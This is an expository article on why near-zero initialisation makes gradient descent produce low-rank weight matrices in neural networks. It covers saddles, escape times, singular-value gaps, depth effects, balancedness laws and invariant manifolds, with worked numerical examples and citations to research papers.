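# Why near-zero initialisation gives neural networks low-rank weights

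## Small random weights, gradient descent and matrix rank

A neural network passes an input, a list of numbers, through a series of layers to produce an output. The adjustable numbers inside the layers are its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. When the starting weights are very close to zero, training tends to enlarge them along a few directions and leave the rest small, so the layers' weight matrices end up close to low-rank matrices. The effect is clearest in networks simple enough to analyse by hand.

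The training objective contains no term that favours low-rank weights. Large networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the training method reaches some of them rather than others. This preference is called the method's implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys attempts to characterise it, which researchers pursue mainly because they believe it explains why oversized networks still predict well on new data. In a partly observed table, for example, the missing cells can hold any values without affecting the fit to the observed ones, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the missing values are right. A preference for low rank would determine how those cells are filled.

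### Layers, loss and rank

A layer with n inputs and m outputs has an m × n weight matrix, W. It multiplies its input vector x by W and then, in most networks, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear network skips the nonlinear step, so with L layers it multiplies x by the product of its weight matrices, A = W_L⋯W₁. Training adjusts the individual matrices rather than A itself, which makes even a linear network behave quite differently from ordinary linear regression.

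The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets, for example the sum of squared errors. Gradient descent computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves the weights a small step downhill and repeats. Most theorems concern gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights θ follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The weights stop changing wherever the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a minimum or a saddle, where moving the weights in some directions would still lower the loss.

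The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) illustrates rank. It sends the unit vector along (1, 1) to a vector of length √45 ≈ 6.71, and the unit vector along (1, −1) to one of length √5 ≈ 2.24. These are the largest and smallest lengths it gives any unit vector, and they are its singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which here is 2. The matrix is also the sum of two rank-one matrices, one for each singular value. The matrix for the larger singular value has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the matrix for the smaller has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Dropping the second matrix leaves the best rank-one approximation of the original.

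Rank counts every direction in a matrix, however weak. Shrinking the smaller piece a thousandfold leaves the rank at 2, though for practical purposes the matrix now has one direction. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, reflects the change. It is 50/45 ≈ 1.11 for the original matrix and about 1.0000001 for the shrunken one. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes that the stable rank always lies between 1 and the rank and varies continuously with the matrix. But according to *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024), it satisfies none of the fundamental properties of ordinary rank. One such property is that the rank of a sum never exceeds the sum of the ranks. The diagonal matrices with entries (10, 1, 1) and (−9, 0, 0) have stable ranks 1.02 and 1, but their sum is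 the identity, whose stable rank is 3. So adding a change of low stable rank to a starting matrix of low stable rank need not give a result of low stable rank.

### Why zero weights never move and tiny ones do

The smallest two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a number a and then by a number b. Suppose the product should equal some positive y, and let the loss be ½(y − ab)². Gradient flow gives

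da/dt = (y − ab)b and db/dt = (y − ab)a.

If a and b are both exactly zero, both rates are zero, so a and b never change. This point is a saddle, where the loss is y²/2 and raising a and b together would lower it. A one-layer network does not get stuck at zero, because its single weight w obeys dw/dt = y − w. Networks with matrices in place of a and b get stuck for the same reason, since the gradient for each layer contains all the other layers as factors and is zero when they are zero.

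Starting every weight at the same non-zero constant does not help much either. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that all the neurons in a hidden layer (its individual output units) then receive the same gradient, so they stay identical throughout training. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) makes the same point about zero weights in networks that also have biases, which are constants added to each neuron's input. Drawing the weights at random makes the neurons differ and moves the weights off the saddle.

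A tiny random start is enough for the weights to leave the origin. While ab is negligible compared with y, the two equations reduce to da/dt ≈ yb and db/dt ≈ ya, so the sum a + b grows like e^(yt) and the difference a − b decays like e^(−yt). The weights fail to escape only if a and b start as exact opposites, which has probability zero. For matrices, the growth rate differs between directions, and the low rank arises because the fastest direction can grow much larger than the others while all the weights are still small.

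### Vanishing initialisation

To make "very small" precise, theorists fix one random draw θ₀, start training from αθ₀, and let the initialisation scale α go to zero while the size of the network stays fixed. This limit, vanishing initialisation, needs care about time. Let a and b both start at α in the example above. The product w = ab then obeys dw/dt = 2w(y − w), and the solution is

w(t) = y / (1 + (y/α² − 1)e^(−2yt)).

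The order in which t goes to infinity and α goes to zero matters. For any fixed α above zero, w tends to y as t goes to infinity, which is a perfect fit. If α goes to zero at a fixed t, w tends to 0 and the network learns nothing. This happens because the time needed to approach y grows without bound as α shrinks. With y = 1, for example, the product w reaches half its target at t ≈ 6.9 if α is a thousandth and at t ≈ 13.8 if α is a millionth.

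Researchers who state results about small initialisation therefore have to specify how they treat time. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, train to convergence and then let α go to zero, the usual order for studying the final solution. Studies of the training path shift or rescale time instead. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, measure time from near the moment the weights leave the origin, because at any fixed time the weights tend to zero with α. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, slow time down by a power of α. They fit tensors (arrays with three or more indices) and find that in their model the random initial weights still determine the order in which training learns the components,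 however small α becomes.

Width raises the same issue. One limit takes α to zero in a network of fixed width, and another takes the width to infinity while the weights shrink at some rate tied to it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) warn in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such limits do not commute in many theoretical settings.

### Lazy and rich training

Wide networks can fit their data in two ways. In the lazy regime, each weight barely moves, but the small shifts of so many weights add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves like its first-order approximation around the starting point. It acts as a kernel method, which compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity, here called the neural tangent kernel, and the features its hidden layers compute hardly change. In the rich regime, the weights move far and the features adapt to the data.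 Simon and colleagues trace the difference to scale. As the width grows, multiplying the last layer by width^(−1/2) gives lazy training, while multiplying it by width^(−1) gives rich training because the weights must move further to compensate. Even smaller initial weights often lead to the greedy low-rank behaviour, in which the network learns parts of the task one after another.

Width is not essential to the contrast. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and co-workers in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. When they multiply the output by 0.1, the weight vectors grow and gather around the three target directions. When they multiply it by 30, the weight vectors barely move, even though the loss falls.

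For one family of models the transition has an exact formula. In a diagonal linear network the weight matrices are diagonal, so each input coordinate has its own coefficient w_i, built from products of a first-layer weight u and a second-layer weight v. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, consider a start at which the network's output is zero, and assume that gradient flow reaches a perfect fit. They prove that among all perfect fits it then picks the one with the lowest total cost, where the cost of a coefficient w has slope

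½ arcsinh(2w/√k), with √k = 2(u₀² + v₀²).

Here u₀ and v₀ are the starting weights. When they are large, the slope is nearly proportional to w, so the function being minimised is nearly quadratic and gradient flow selects the fit with the smallest sum of squares. As they shrink to zero, the slope becomes almost the same for all positive w, and gradient flow selects the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose the data impose only 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. Large starting weights then give (0.8, 0.4), and vanishing ones give (1, 0). The singular values of a diagonal matrix are the absolute values of its diagonal entries, so the first solution has rank 2 and the second rank 1. Since k depends on u₀² + v₀² and not on the product u₀v₀, a start with one layer much larger than the other is lazier than a balanced start with the same product.

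*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks (2025)* finds that a smaller initialisation scale α improves predictions when the true coefficients are sparse, but slows training by reducing the exponential rate at which the loss falls.

### How far the start is from a minimum and from a saddle

For linear networks, Jacot and colleagues describe the two regimes geometrically. They give every hidden layer the same width and draw all weights independently from a Gaussian with variance width^(−p). They require p to be at least 1 − 1/L, because a smaller p makes the output grow without bound as the width grows. The theorem assumes that the loss is a convex function of the product matrix A, and that its set of minimisers is non-empty, has measure zero and excludes the zero matrix. As the width grows, the distances from the starting weights scale as follows.

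| Variance exponent | To the nearest global minimum | To the nearest saddle | Consequence for the rank of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 1 | width^(−(1−p)(L−1)/2), shrinking | width^((1−p)/2), growing | no low-rank bias |
| p = 1 | constant | constant | in between; sensitive to constant factors |
| p > 1 | constant | width^(−(p−1)/2), shrinking | low-rank bias (conjectured, with experiments) |

Ignoring constants, a network with four layers of width 10,000 starts about 0.03 from a minimum and 3 from a saddle when p = 0.75. When p = 2, it starts at a distance of order 1 from the minimum and 0.01 from the saddle.

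When p is below 1, the layers beneath the last one multiply to a matrix whose singular values grow with width, so a slight change to the last layer is enough to produce any output needed to fit the data. When p is above 1, the product A is close to zero, and the weights must move a fixed distance to produce the target. The starting point is also close to a saddle, because setting the first and last layers to zero produces one and those two layers hold few weights. That saddle leaves the middle layers at their random values, so it is not the origin. In networks with three or more layers and p between 1 and 2, the distance to the origin grows with width. Being near a saddle means being near zero only for smaller initialisations, which is why Jacot and colleagues prove their results on the training path for α → 0 at fixed width and only conjecture that all p above 1 behave alike.

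The exponent also does not apply directly to common initialisation schemes, because Jacot and colleagues use one variance for every layer. Common schemes set each layer's variance according to its number of inputs, and so treat the first layer differently.

In their matrix-completion experiment, a linear network is trained on 20% of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 and has to predict the rest. For p below 1, the learned matrix is almost full-rank, and its test error is about the same as that of predicting zero everywhere, or worse. For p above 1, the test error approaches zero, and the transition between the two outcomes becomes sharper as the width grows. Rank is measured here by counting singular values of at least 0.1, and "rank" in experiments nearly always means rank up to a tolerance.

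### Three claims that go by the name "low rank"

That experiment measured the rank of A, the product of all the layers. Other work reports the rank of an individual weight matrix, or of the change in it since the start of training. Each weight matrix may have low rank, the change in the weights may have low rank, and the learned function may be simple, but none of these properties implies the other two.

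*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can make a low-rank change to weights that are not themselves low-rank. Its theorem covers two-layer networks with a smooth activation function and a fixed second layer, where all the singular values of the first layer start at the same small number ε. With d input dimensions and K outputs, almost all the change to the first layer happens within a 2K-dimensional subspace. In one of the paper's experiments, on a deeper network with d = 32 and K = 4, the remaining 24 directions of the first layer change very slowly, so the matrix keeps its full rank. Whether it is *approximately* low-rank depends on the scale of the initial weights. If the eight active singular values reach 1 and the other 24 are 0.1, the stable rank is 8.24; if the other 24 are 1, it is 32. As the initial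 weights approach zero, the change makes up nearly all of the final matrix, so a low-rank change produces approximately low-rank weights.

A weight matrix can also end at low rank after a high-rank change. If it starts at rank 100 and ends at rank 5, the change has rank at least 95, because training had to cancel most of the random start.

Networks with low-rank weights can also compute complicated functions. If the first layer of a ReLU network has rank one, every neuron receives the same weighted sum of the inputs, but neurons with different biases can together produce a curve with as many bends as there are neurons. Sometimes the low rank makes no difference to the function at all. Vardi describes linear networks with one output, trained as classifiers until the loss reaches zero. Their hidden weight matrices converge to rank one, and they learn the same classifier that a single layer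 would. For regression, Azulay and colleagues prove that two-layer linear networks with vanishing initialisation select the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, just as linear regression started from zero does.

A network can compute a simple function without low-rank weights. For example, consider a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. Its first layer copies the inputs into the first two hidden neurons, and its second layer uses only the other two, which are always zero. The network therefore outputs zero for every input, even though both weight matrices have rank 2, the highest their shapes allow.

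## How the weights of a linear network first leave zero

The example with two weights a and b had a single growth rate, y. A two-layer linear network with matrices in place of a and b has one growth rate for each singular value of a matrix computed from the training data. The gaps between these rates, together with the initialisation scale, determine how close to low rank the weights are when they leave zero.

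### One growth rate for each singular value

Let the network compute W₂W₁x, and let the loss be half the average squared error. Two averages over the training set determine the gradient. The input-output correlation matrix M is the average of yxᵀ, so each of its entries measures how strongly one output varies with one input. The matrix C is the average of xxᵀ and does the same for pairs of inputs. Gradient flow gives

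dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁C) and dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ.

If every weight has size about α, the product W₂W₁ has size about α², and the bracket differs from M only by a term of that order. While the weights are small, the equations therefore reduce to

dW₁/dt ≈ W₂ᵀM and dW₂/dt ≈ MW₁ᵀ.

These equations are linear and apply to each hidden neuron separately. A neuron with incoming weights u (a row of W₁) and outgoing weights v (a column of W₂) follows du/dt ≈ Mᵀv and dv/dt ≈ Mu.

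The singular value decomposition splits M into rank-one pieces, M = s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + ⋯, with the singular values s₁, s₂, … in decreasing order. The vectors r_k are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the q_k are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Let b_k be the component of u along r_k, and c_k the component of v along q_k. Then

db_k/dt ≈ s_k c_k and dc_k/dt ≈ s_k b_k.

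This is the two-weight example with s_k in place of y, so the two components soon become nearly equal and both grow like e^(s_k t).

Now suppose every component starts at size α. The first direction reaches size 1 when αe^(s₁t) = 1, which happens at t = ln(1/α)/s₁. At that moment the second direction has size

αe^(s₂t) = α · (1/α)^(s₂/s₁) = α^(1 − s₂/s₁).

The exponent is positive whenever s₂ is smaller than s₁, so this leftover shrinks to zero with α.

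Let M be the matrix from the earlier example, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its singular values are 6.71 and 2.24, the second exactly a third of the first. Starting from α = 10⁻⁴, the first direction reaches size 1 at t ≈ 1.4, when the second has size 0.002. At that time, the incoming weights of nearly every hidden neuron are close to a multiple of (1, 1), and the outgoing weights are close to a multiple of (1, 3). The random start affects only which multiple each neuron has. A matrix whose rows or columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, so both layers are now approximately rank-one, although neither was at the start.

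Most of this happens while the loss is still flat. With s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.5 and α = 10⁻⁴, the first direction is ten times as large as the second at t = 4.6, halfway to the escape. But the first direction's size is still only 0.01, so each neuron contributes about 10⁻⁴ to the product of the layers. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) calls this silent alignment.

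### Low rank needs a gap in the data

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) prove the formula for the leftover part of the weights when the initial weights are random. They draw the initial weights independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation α and allow r directions to share the largest singular value. When the part of the weights along those r directions reaches a constant size, the rest is almost surely of order α^(1 − s_(r+1)/s₁).

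The theorem concerns the linear equations, which stop being accurate once the weights are close to 1 in size, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. If the first direction has grown only to a small constant δ, the leftover is δ^(s₂/s₁) α^(1 − s₂/s₁), which contains the same power of α.

The formula gives these leftovers, with s₁ set to 1:

| Initialisation scale α | Time for the first direction to reach size 1 | Leftover if s₂/s₁ = 0.5 | Leftover if s₂/s₁ = 0.9 | Leftover if s₂/s₁ = 0.99 |
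|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

At α = 10⁻⁴, a ratio of 0.5 leaves a second direction of size 0.01, which is negligible for most purposes. A ratio of 0.9 leaves one of size 0.4, and reducing that to 0.01 would require α = 10⁻²⁰. At a realistic initialisation scale, low rank therefore requires a clear gap between the data's singular values as well as small weights. Theorems about vanishing initialisation can hide this requirement, because any gap is wide enough as α goes to zero.

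The product W₂W₁ looks closer to rank one than the layers do. Each of its components multiplies one factor from each layer, so the leftover in the product is the square of the leftover in a layer. For the ratio 0.9 at α = 10⁻⁴, the leftover is 0.4 in a layer and 0.16 in the product.

The effect disappears if the singular values of M are all equal. For example, suppose a network learns to copy its input and the inputs are white, meaning that C is the identity matrix. Then M is also the identity, so all its singular values are 1 and every direction grows at the same rate. The weights leave zero as a magnified version of their random start, with no low-rank structure beyond what the layer sizes impose. If only the top r singular values are equal, the weights leave zero with approximate rank r.

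Zhang and colleagues check this in simulations with three singular values proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ). Lowering κ brings the values closer together and shortens the flat stretches in the loss. At κ = 0, only the first flat stretch remains, and the network then learns all three directions at once. Adding hidden neurons has little effect once there are enough to represent every direction, because M gives all the neurons the same growth rates.

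They also train networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell apart pairs of MNIST handwritten digits, with starting weights of standard deviation 10⁻⁶. For each pair, they report the singular value that governs the first escape from zero and the one that governs the next stage, after the network has fitted its best rank-one map. These are 4.62 and 1.38 for the digits 3 and 5, but 4.20 and 3.90 for 0 and 1. The value for the next stage can't be smaller than s₂, so it gives an upper limit on the leftover, which is about 0.00006 for 3 and 5 and about 0.37 for 0 and 1. At the same starting scale, this limit therefore guarantees a nearly rank-one escape for 3 and 5 but not for 0 and 1.

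### Exact solutions from special starting points

The linear equations describe only the beginning of training. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the full two-layer equations for white inputs and a special class of starting weights. With these weights, W₁ sends each input direction r_k to its own hidden direction, perpendicular to the others, and W₂ sends that hidden direction to q_k. The singular directions then never interact, and each has its own pair of scalars that obey the two-weight equations throughout training.

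If the two scalars of a direction start equal, their product follows the S-shaped curve given earlier for w = ab, with s_k in place of y. Starting from a small value u₀, the product takes a time of about (1/s_k) ln(s_k/u₀) to come within u₀ of its target s_k. A direction with half the singular value takes roughly twice as long.

Small random weights don't belong to this special class, so Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations. Their task had 32 perpendicular input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a binary tree. The formula approximated the growth of each direction from random weights reasonably well, but it left out competition between the directions, which delays learning after a random start.

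Later work dropped the assumption that the weights start aligned, at least for the escape from zero. Atanasov and colleagues showed that small random weights become aligned in two-layer networks with one output, and Zhang and colleagues extended the result to several outputs. This early phase doesn't require white inputs either, since C drops out of the equations near zero. White inputs are harder to do without over the whole of training, and even the closed-form solutions that start from other balanced weights, including those in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), assume them.

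When the inputs are not white, the first direction to grow can be far from the one the network must eventually learn. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, study a single-output target y = β · x, where β is a fixed vector, with inputs that vary much more along one direction than along the others. For one output, M is the single row βᵀC, so the weights first grow along Cβ instead of β. In one of their simulations, the variance is 21 along the high-variance direction and 1 along every other. The target β lies 73° from the high-variance direction, but Cβ lies only 9° from it, so the weights start growing along a direction 64° away from β. The loss drops sharply during this growth, then declines smoothly while the weights turn towards β.

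With one output, M has only one nonzero singular value, so the gap condition holds automatically, and the leftover stays at order α.

### Three or more layers

Near zero, each extra layer adds another small factor to the gradient of every other layer. Take a chain of L scalar weights that all equal a, with target y. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = a^(L−1)(y − a^L) ≈ ya^(L−1) near zero.

For L = 2, the weight a grows by a fixed percentage per unit of time. For L = 3, the percentage is proportional to a, so a tiny weight barely grows. The saddle at zero is flatter for L = 3. With L layers, all derivatives of the loss up to order L − 1 vanish at zero, so there is a downhill direction in the second derivatives for L = 2, but for L = 3 these derivatives are zero.

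Solving the approximate equation gives the time for the weight to grow from α to 1. It is ln(1/α)/y for L = 2 and (α^(−(L−2)) − 1)/((L − 2)y) for larger L. With y = 1, the times are:

| Initialisation scale α | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 9,999 | 50,000,000 |

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 takes 100 steps per unit of time, so at α = 10⁻³ the two-layer chain needs about 700 steps to leave zero, the three-layer chain about 100,000 and the four-layer chain about 50 million. Halving α adds 70 steps for two layers, but doubles the step count for three layers and quadruples it for four.

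Growth is also more abrupt in the deeper chains. For L = 3 and α = 10⁻³, the weight is a = 1/(1000 − t). By t = 500 it has only doubled, to 0.002. It reaches 0.01 at t = 900 and 0.1 at t = 990, and the rest of its growth happens in the last ten units of time. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

Jacot and colleagues show that the escape time for networks with weight matrices is also of order log(1/α) for L = 2 and α^(−(L−2)) for L above 2.

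Their main theorem describes the weights at the moment of escape for any convex, twice-differentiable loss on the product matrix A that does not have a minimum at A = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to A at A = 0 replaces M. With squared error, this gradient is M up to a constant factor. In matrix completion, it is proportional to the table of observed entries with zeros in the missing cells. The theorem requires the gradient's largest singular value to be strictly larger than the second largest, but it does not require white inputs or aligned starting weights.

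In the limit of vanishing initialisation, with time measured from the escape, the weights follow the path of a network with one neuron in each hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. Every weight matrix in the wide network has rank one along this path. As the path leaves the origin, the first layer projects the input onto the top singular direction r₁, each middle layer maps a single hidden direction to one in the next layer, and the last layer produces output along q₁. The random initialisation affects only the timing and which hidden directions carry the signal. The path leads close to a second saddle, but the theorem does not cover what happens after that.

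Jacot and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 for networks of up to three layers, and with probability at least 1/2 for deeper ones. The bound of 1/2 comes from a symmetry. Near zero, the change in the loss is approximately a sum of terms with exactly one factor from each layer, so reversing the sign of W₁ reverses the sign of the change. Half of all random starts therefore have a lower approximate loss than the origin, and gradient flow, which never increases this loss, can't take them there.

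The other half might get stuck at a saddle where some layers are zero and others are not. In a three-layer network with one non-zero layer, moving the two zero layers together lowers the loss to second order, and random starts almost surely avoid saddles of this kind. In a four-layer network with one non-zero layer, the loss changes only when all three zero layers move, so the second derivatives don't identify a direction that lowers it. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the probability is still 1 at every depth.

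*Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) supports the conjecture in the special case of networks with one output and hidden layers about as wide as the input, trained on data whose variances follow a power law. The paper proves that, for any fixed depth, a small random start escapes with probability approaching 1 as the input dimension grows, and it obtains the same escape times. It also shows that each layer's distance from a rank-one matrix stays within a constant multiple of the initialisation scale.

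### What depth changes besides the waiting time

Depth can sharpen the separation between directions. In the aligned starts of Saxe and colleagues, direction k of a deep network has one scalar per layer, and if these all equal a_k, they obey da_k/dt ≈ s_k a_k^(L−1) near zero. Suppose two directions start at α = 10⁻⁴, with s₂/s₁ = 0.9. When the first direction reaches 1, the second has size 0.4 in a two-layer network but 0.001 in a three-layer network. The gap is larger in the three-layer network because a direction's relative growth rate increases with its size, whereas in the two-layer network it stays constant.

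For the same reason, aligned deep networks are sensitive to their starting sizes. If the second direction started 12% larger than the first, it would reach size 1 first despite its smaller singular value. Random starts avoid this outcome in the limit of small α. Jacot and colleagues show that an escape along a weaker direction is unstable, because a small component along the strongest direction grows faster and overtakes it. At values of α used in practice, that component may not have time to overtake if the gap between the singular values is narrow.

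In deep networks (L > 2), the alignment also takes about as long as the escape. Atanasov and colleagues find no strict separation between the two timescales, although in their experiments the alignment tends to come before the large drop in the loss.

The long wait comes from having many small layers, so a deep network can avoid it if its layers start larger. Saxe and colleagues trained aligned linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices on MNIST, and gave each direction a starting strength of 0.001 in the product of all the layers. With 99 layers, each layer contributes a factor of about 0.93, which is close to 1. With the step size tuned for each depth, the number of training steps levelled off as depth increased. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) reach a matching conclusion for smooth activation functions in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. In their result, the exponent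 in the escape time depends on how many layers start small, not on the total depth.

When every layer starts small, the time spent near zero can cancel other benefits of depth. In the power-law setting, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae prove that deeper linear networks reduce the loss at a faster asymptotic rate on difficult tasks, where much of the target lies along input directions with little variance. For small initialisation, however, they count time only after the weights have escaped from near zero. A four-layer network that begins at α = 10⁻⁴ would first need the 50 million units of time given in the table to escape.

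## Why low-rank weights stay low-rank

A linear network's weights can be approximately low-rank when they first grow away from zero, but most of the fitting happens later, and the weak directions could grow then and raise the rank. Gradient flow restricts this growth in two ways. It keeps adjacent layers balanced, so a layer can't build up strong directions that the next layer doesn't use. It also preserves certain relations between neurons, such as one neuron's weights being a multiple of another's, which keeps the weight matrices low-rank.

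### Balanced layers have matching singular values

With G standing for M − W₂W₁C, the earlier gradient-flow equations for a two-layer linear network become

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = GW₁ᵀ.

The product rule gives

d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂ and d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt = W₁GᵀW₂ + W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ.

The two right-hand sides are equal, so the imbalance between the layers, D = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, never changes. This is the balancedness law. In the network with two weights a and b, a² − b² stays constant. If a and b start equal, they stay equal and move in a straight line from the saddle at zero to a minimum, as *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates.

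The derivation works for any G, so the law holds for any data and any differentiable loss. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves it for any two adjacent layers with no activation function between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear. If a ReLU separates the layers, only a weaker law about the size of each neuron's weights holds.

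The eigenvalues of W₁W₁ᵀ are the squared singular values of W₁, and those of W₂ᵀW₂ are the squared singular values of W₂. If D is zero, the two layers have the same nonzero singular values. They also share hidden directions, so the singular values of the product W₂W₁ are the squares of either layer's. Each layer then has the same rank as the map the network computes, however many hidden neurons there are.

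A small random start is not exactly balanced, but its imbalance is of order α² and remains so while the weights grow to size 1. The squared singular values of the two layers can't differ by more than the largest absolute eigenvalue of D. Gradient flow from a tiny start therefore can't reach the earlier example of a network that outputs zero although both of its layers have rank 2, because that network's imbalance is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, −1 and −1.

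The law also limits how many directions can grow. With k outputs, W₂ has at most k nonzero singular values. Since W₁W₁ᵀ = D + W₂ᵀW₂, at most k singular values of the first layer can exceed its largest starting singular value. In the MNIST experiment of Zhang and colleagues, with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and two outputs, that starting value is about 10⁻⁶ × (√1000 + √784) ≈ 0.00006. Under gradient flow, the layer's third singular value can never exceed this. The experiment used ordinary gradient steps on small batches, and the third singular value stayed close to zero.

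*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves, for a class of models that includes linear networks, that weights are balanced exactly when they have minimum norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares among weights that give the same function. For example, multiplying one layer of a balanced linear network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the product unchanged but increases the sum of squares. Gradient flow that starts from balanced weights keeps them at minimum norm.

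The law only partly determines the final weights. For two-layer networks of 2 × 2 matrices, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that the imbalance determines the singular values of both final layers but leaves a one-dimensional family of minimisers that training could reach.

### Real training steps keep the balance only approximately

Gradient descent with step size η changes the imbalance a little at every step. Multiplying out one step shows that the terms of order η cancel, which leaves a change of

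η²(W₂ᵀGGᵀW₂ − W₁GᵀGW₁ᵀ).

For two weights, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(y − ab)². With a step size of 0.01 and an error of 1, the difference shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step, so the weights become slightly more balanced. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) finds that, in a two-factor model, finite steps violate the law systematically, towards flatter regions of the loss. For matrices, Du and colleagues prove that two layers stay nearly balanced if the step size shrinks somewhat faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps taken.

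Other optimisers may not preserve the balance even with infinitely small steps. Sign descent, for example, moves every weight at the same speed. If a and b are positive and their product is below the target, both rise together and a − b stays constant. But a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), so any imbalance grows. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, compare gradient descent with several optimisers, including Adam and Muon, which are used to train large models. They keep the layers balanced under every optimiser by assuming that the layers start aligned with the target and that each optimiser preserves this alignment.

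### Relations between neurons that training preserves

Balancedness compares one layer with the next. A different argument compares the neurons within a layer. In a linear network, a hidden neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v follows

du/dt = Gᵀv and dv/dt = Gu.

G depends on all the neurons, but it is the same matrix for each. Suppose a third neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal twice the first neuron's minus the second's. Their rates of change then satisfy the same relation, so the relation continues to hold. If every neuron starts as a multiple of one neuron, both layers have rank one throughout training.

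Suppose each row of a table holds one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Gradient flow multiplies every row by the same invertible matrix, so the table's rank never changes. A network that starts with a rank-one table can therefore never learn a map of rank two. A random start gives a table of full rank, which can't reach exactly low rank in finite time, though its weak directions can become small compared with the strong ones.

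Zhang and colleagues prove which relations survive for other kinds of neuron. The answer depends on how a neuron's output varies with its incoming weights:

| Property of the neuron | Example | Relation that gradient flow preserves |
|---|---|---|
| None required | Sigmoid | Two neurons have equal weights |
| Output is zero when the incoming weights are zero | Tanh, quadratic | A neuron has zero weights |
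| Doubling the incoming weights doubles the output | ReLU | One neuron's weights are a positive multiple of another's |
| Output is linear in the incoming weights | Linear | One neuron's weights are any linear combination of the others' |

Neurons that preserve one relation in the table also preserve those above it, so linear neurons preserve all four and ReLU neurons the first three. Each relation applies to the incoming and outgoing weights together. A ReLU neuron with twice the weights of another is active on the same inputs, and its gradient is twice as large, so the factor of two persists. A factor of −2 would not persist, because the two neurons would be active on opposite inputs. The theorem also covers convolutional networks and attention layers, with kernels or attention heads in place of neurons.

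The weights that satisfy one of these relations form an invariant manifold, a set that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. A network with such weights computes a function that a narrower network could also compute. For example, if one ReLU neuron has γ times the weights of another, we can delete it and multiply the other's outgoing weights by 1 + γ² without changing the function. Each further relation lets us remove another neuron. The number of neurons left is the effective width, which in a linear network limits the rank of the weights.

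Unlike the balancedness law, these relations hold exactly for finite steps, because related neurons receive related gradients at every step. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, prove a case of this for linear networks with one hidden layer and one output. They set each neuron's initial incoming weights to its outgoing weight times a shared vector, which is a combination of the training inputs. The first layer then keeps this rank-one form at every step of gradient descent, as long as the outgoing weights never all become zero.

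### Narrow networks inside wide ones

The invariant manifolds contain saddles, which help explain why low rank lasts beyond the escape from zero. A network with one hidden neuron has zero gradient at its best fit. If the neuron is split into two copies that keep its incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights 30 to 70, the wider network computes the same function. Its gradient is still zero, because every part of it is equal or proportional to a part of the old one. Adding a neuron with zero weights also preserves the function and the zero gradient, provided that the neuron's output is zero.

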